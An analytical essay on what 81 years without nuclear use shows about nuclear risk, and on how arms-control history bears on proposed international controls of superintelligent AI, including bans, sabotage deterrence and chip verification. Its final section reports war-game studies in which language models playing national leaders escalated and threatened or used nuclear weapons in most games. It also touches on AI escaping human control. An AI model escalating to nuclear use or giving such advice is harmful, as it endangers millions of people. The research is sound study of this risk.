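Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962, took about half a day to reach Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that American planes were flying to help the *Liberty*, a US Navy ship that Israel had attacked. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war.

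Other precautions followed. The United States stopped routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers after the Thule crash, and gradually fitted more of its weapons with locks that open only with a code. The superpowers agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, in 1972 to follow rules for preventing incidents at sea, and in 1988 to give notice of long-range missile launches.

These steps were easier than limiting arsenals because neither government could gain from an accident. A lock on a country's own bombs is useful whatever its rival does, so self-interest is enough to explain it. But safety can conflict with the ability to retaliate. A lock that stops a rogue officer could also prevent retaliation if an attack killed everyone who knew the code. The United States still keeps land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes because it fears losing them in an attack, even though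 this leaves less time to recognize a false alarm.

A hotline helps only if governments use it promptly. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. The two countries had a military hotline, but India publicly explained the mistake only two days later, after Pakistan had complained.

### What 81 peaceful years can prove

The 44 percent chance of 81 years without nuclear use assumes a constant yearly risk of 1 percent. The same calculation for other risks shows how much a peaceful record leaves open:

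| Yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 92% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |

By the usual 95 percent standard, researchers reject a yearly risk only if the observed record would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring at that risk. The record alone therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 3.6 percent. The record is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, although the danger over the next 50 years is about eight times greater at 1 percent.

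The actual risk was not constant. If Kennedy's one-in-three guess was right, the Cuban missile crisis alone carried as much risk as a 0.5 percent chance of war in each of the 81 years. The engineer Martin Hellman argues that near misses can help estimate the risk even without a nuclear war to study. He concludes that the world would need great luck to get through more than a handful of crises like that of 1962. At Kennedy's odds, the chance of getting through four of them would be about 20 percent. But this method requires estimating how close each crisis came to war, which historians still dispute.

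The count of peaceful years is also subject to survivorship bias. Nobody would be left to count them after a nuclear war that killed everyone, so anyone counting will find that no such war has happened, however high the risk was.

Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, which makes the problem smaller, and it hardly matters for a small attack such as a single nuclear torpedo at sea. One way to account for survivors is to weight each possible history by the number of people who would be alive in it. If a nuclear war would have halved the population, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 4.4 percent. If it would have left one person in a hundred, the limit rises to about 8.9 percent. If it would have left no one, there is no limit. Some philosophers reject this weighting because anyone is more likely to be alive to ask the question if the risk was low.

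### What experts and forecasters expect

Because the historical record is little help in estimating the risk, researchers have asked people to judge it directly. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy, most with at least five years of relevant experience, and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. A sample of the American public gave a median of 10 percent.

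The superforecasters had shown their skill mostly on questions about the next few months, so they may be less accurate about a rare event 20 years away. The experts may overestimate a danger they work on every day. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the more likely outcome even if the estimate was right.

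Estimates also vary widely, and Williams and colleagues note that some earlier forecasts of catastrophic events differed by several orders of magnitude. Some estimates apply only if a particular event occurs. Bunn reports, for example, that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, asks strategists and professional forecasters what they expect in the next ten years. In the survey reported by Malay Mail (2025), 51.6 percent thought nobody would use a nuclear weapon in that period. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* reports that the next survey, in November and December 2025, had 447 respondents from 72 countries, and that 40 percent of them expected another world war. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If the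 remaining 48 percent in the earlier survey were the actual chance of nuclear use within ten years, the yearly risk would be over 6 percent, and the chance of going 81 years without nuclear use would be less than 1 percent.

Williams and colleagues also asked what would reduce the danger. One of the experts' favorite measures was a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 25 percent, while the median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 15 percent. Every nuclear-armed state would benefit from fewer misunderstandings, but the median expert saw only a 15 percent chance that governments would act to create the network within three years.

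## The nuclear precedent in debates about AI agreements

Some people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity cite nuclear restraint since 1945 as evidence that governments could agree to prevent that outcome. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any government that understood the danger would sign a ban and help enforce it "out of fear for their own lives". They argue that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them because there are no winners in a nuclear holocaust. If a leader did not understand the danger of AI, they say, a coalition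 of major powers could threaten force and use it as a last resort. "This method has worked before," they write, citing eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war and the American strike on Iran in June 2025.

### Would fear be enough?

This argument works only if leaders come to believe that superintelligence would kill them, and if that belief removes their reasons to build it. Governments that believe it must also be able to stop those that don't.

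Leaders came to believe that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they had seen Hiroshima, and their fear restrained the use of nuclear weapons much more than the building of them. Stalin ordered his crash program in the same month that the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. North Korea has also refrained from using nuclear weapons, but it did build them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the building of superintelligent AI.

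They could reply that building superintelligence would itself be fatal, so it is more like launching nuclear missiles than owning them. If every leader were certain of this, each would do best not to build it, whatever the others did. Self-interest would then restrain AI more strongly than it ever restrained nuclear weapons, which can protect their owner without being fired.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some government might gamble on building advanced AI if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, though they think the real odds are far worse. A leader who expects a rival to build it anyway may accept a much higher risk. Suppose a leader values the present situation at 0, winning the race at 10, losing it at −50 and human extinction at −1,000. If nobody else is building, it makes sense to build only if the chance of extinction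 is below about 1 percent. But suppose a rival is already building, with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and joining the race would give the leader an even chance of winning it. Joining is then the better choice unless it adds more than about 2.4 percentage points to the risk. A frightened leader would much prefer a ban that everyone obeyed, but would still want proof that the rival was obeying it.

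Nuclear non-proliferation has not been enforced as well as an AI ban would need to be. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons after the NPT opened for signature. The world survived those failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive one failure of an AI ban. Governments would have more reason to enforce an AI ban, though. The United States could tolerate a Pakistani bomb because it did not expect the bomb to kill Americans.

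A ban on superintelligence would also require the great powers to restrain each other. The NPT exempted the five nuclear-weapon states, but this ban would bind everyone, as the Baruch Plan would have done. Governments have bombed nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none has bombed a great power's.

Yudkowsky and Soares think another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. But a ban with even a 1 percent risk of failing each year would be more likely than not to fail within that time.

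### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the abilities that make AI dangerous. They argue that governments will instead sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, and that the expectation of sabotage can deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction (MAD), and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

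The sabotage would start with spying and secret interference in training, the long computation that produces an AI model. It could escalate to cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes, and then to threats against targets unrelated to AI. One event that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If the copies sped up progress even tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

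Several details of the proposal come from the Cold War. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses so that each side stayed vulnerable, and governments would similarly agree not to fortify their data centers. They would also build the data centers far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and let rivals inspect the centers.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) calls for disabling a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, acknowledge the difference and compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. The closest precedent is therefore preventive attacks on nuclear programs, which have mostly delayed them.

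Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers that a government loses its project whether it abandons the project or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well try. Even a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter an attack. If a failed AI project costs a government a tenth of what success would bring, rivals need about a 91 percent chance of stopping the project to deter the government from trying.

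They may not be able to get close to that. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that developers can restart training from a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the exercises MIRI's author had seen, American and Chinese players slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them. Threatening broader attacks would be a stronger deterrent but would also bring back the danger of a major war.

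Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only causes delay, because it makes a rival spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods. They also argue that most of these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is a fair defense of having some threat available, but it falls well short of showing that the threat would keep the peace, as MAD is supposed to have done.

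Critics also doubt that governments would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM has no clear red line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is hard to see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid with a cyberattack. But a blackout is obvious, while AI may take over research so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers this circular, because MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections and on inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

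The case for sabotage is weaker if superintelligence would not let one country dominate the rest. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation it could never test. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. On this view, second-strike capability would survive and no country would need to panic about coming second. Fearon does not assess the danger that AI escapes human control, which Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still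 start a war.

Other RAND researchers want to avoid both a race and a standoff. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

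### How similar are AI and nuclear weapons?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found the comparison useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings from past failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But she included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so her review cannot show whether nuclear history is a better guide than the history of other technologies.

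A publication from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues that the comparison is misleading (NIPP 2026). It says that treating AI as a weapon to count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories and talent. It also argues that China would gain by slowing everyone else down while it catches up.

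People agree less about the danger of AI than about the danger of nuclear weapons. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the dispute over AI's risks with the world's reaction to Hiroshima. A smaller AI disaster might persuade governments as Hiroshima did, but if the first disaster were as bad as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Countries would also sacrifice more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up the bomb. A country can run nuclear power stations without having nuclear weapons, and most countries had no enemy that made a bomb worth building. AI is useful in most industries as well as in war. A ban might cover only the most powerful systems, but MIRI notes that an AI model designed to be better at programming is likely to be better at AI research too. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rates the conditions for cooperation on AI as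 worse than those for successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are one person's judgment, and his model treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, which is not how leaders who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs would see it.

Opinions differ most on whether governments could detect cheating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments verified the NPT, the Soviet-American arms treaties and the bans on nuclear testing. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, but weaker early versions did, as in Iraq. Baker thinks verifying limits on AI training could become no harder than verifying these nuclear agreements if governments prepare. They would need a way to check what large groups of AI chips are doing without exposing secrets, and a modest inspection system that they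 could expand quickly. But the nuclear record includes only a few known attempts to cheat, and it would not show any that went undetected.

Jane Vaynman, whose work with Andrew Coe explained why arms control is rare, is more pessimistic. In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's other weapons, but examining an AI model closely enough to tell whether it is military might reveal how the country's weapons work and what makes its companies competitive. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of leading governments and companies that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware.

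*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses the INF Treaty to illustrate what AI verification lacks. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is harmless. Baker's proposal to check the chips instead of the models avoids part of this problem, but a chip inspection can more easily show how much computing a project uses than how dangerous the resulting system will be.

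Chips are also the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to create a model and its performance on standard tests. Few companies can make the best chips, and engineers could design these chips to report their location and shut down if moved illegally. Unlike uranium, however, chips give off no radiation, and a thief can copy a stolen model endlessly. Vaynman and Volpe add that China's DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. Better methods may also let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit that works one year could be too loose the next. Controlling chips could therefore delay a secret project, but probably not for as long as controlling uranium has delayed some bomb programs.

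### AI in nuclear decisions

AI could also make nuclear restraint less reliable. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because each government had reason to keep it whatever the other did, since neither wanted a software error to start a war. It included no way to check compliance. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without a final document, so members agreed on no common rule about AI.

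Even when humans make the final decision, AI can still have a large role in warnings and advice. Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2022 Pentagon strategy for using AI to analyze battlefield information includes plans to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president with ten minutes to respond might have little information beyond such a system's output.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that the games ran to 329 turns and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used a short-range nuclear weapon in 20 of the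 21 games, and that models launched strategic strikes three times. The university's summary says only that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the games.

Earlier experiments produced much less nuclear use. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models made decisions for countries that could also negotiate and trade. All five tended to escalate, but peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Payne started his games in a nuclear crisis, which may explain part of the difference.

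Payne's games cannot show what real governments would do. The models had no cities to lose, and no allies or voters to answer to. Zatsepina (2025) notes in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Kenneth Waltz and others saw the fear of nuclear weapons as a cornerstone of stability. A model may write about that fear without it affecting the model's choices as it would a person's. People did not play the same games for comparison, so the scenarios might have pushed any player toward escalation. In Reid Pauly's records of Cold War games, experienced officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

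The results are more relevant to the advice a government might get from such a model in a crisis. A president who followed that advice and gave the order personally would still be keeping the promise that Biden and Xi made.
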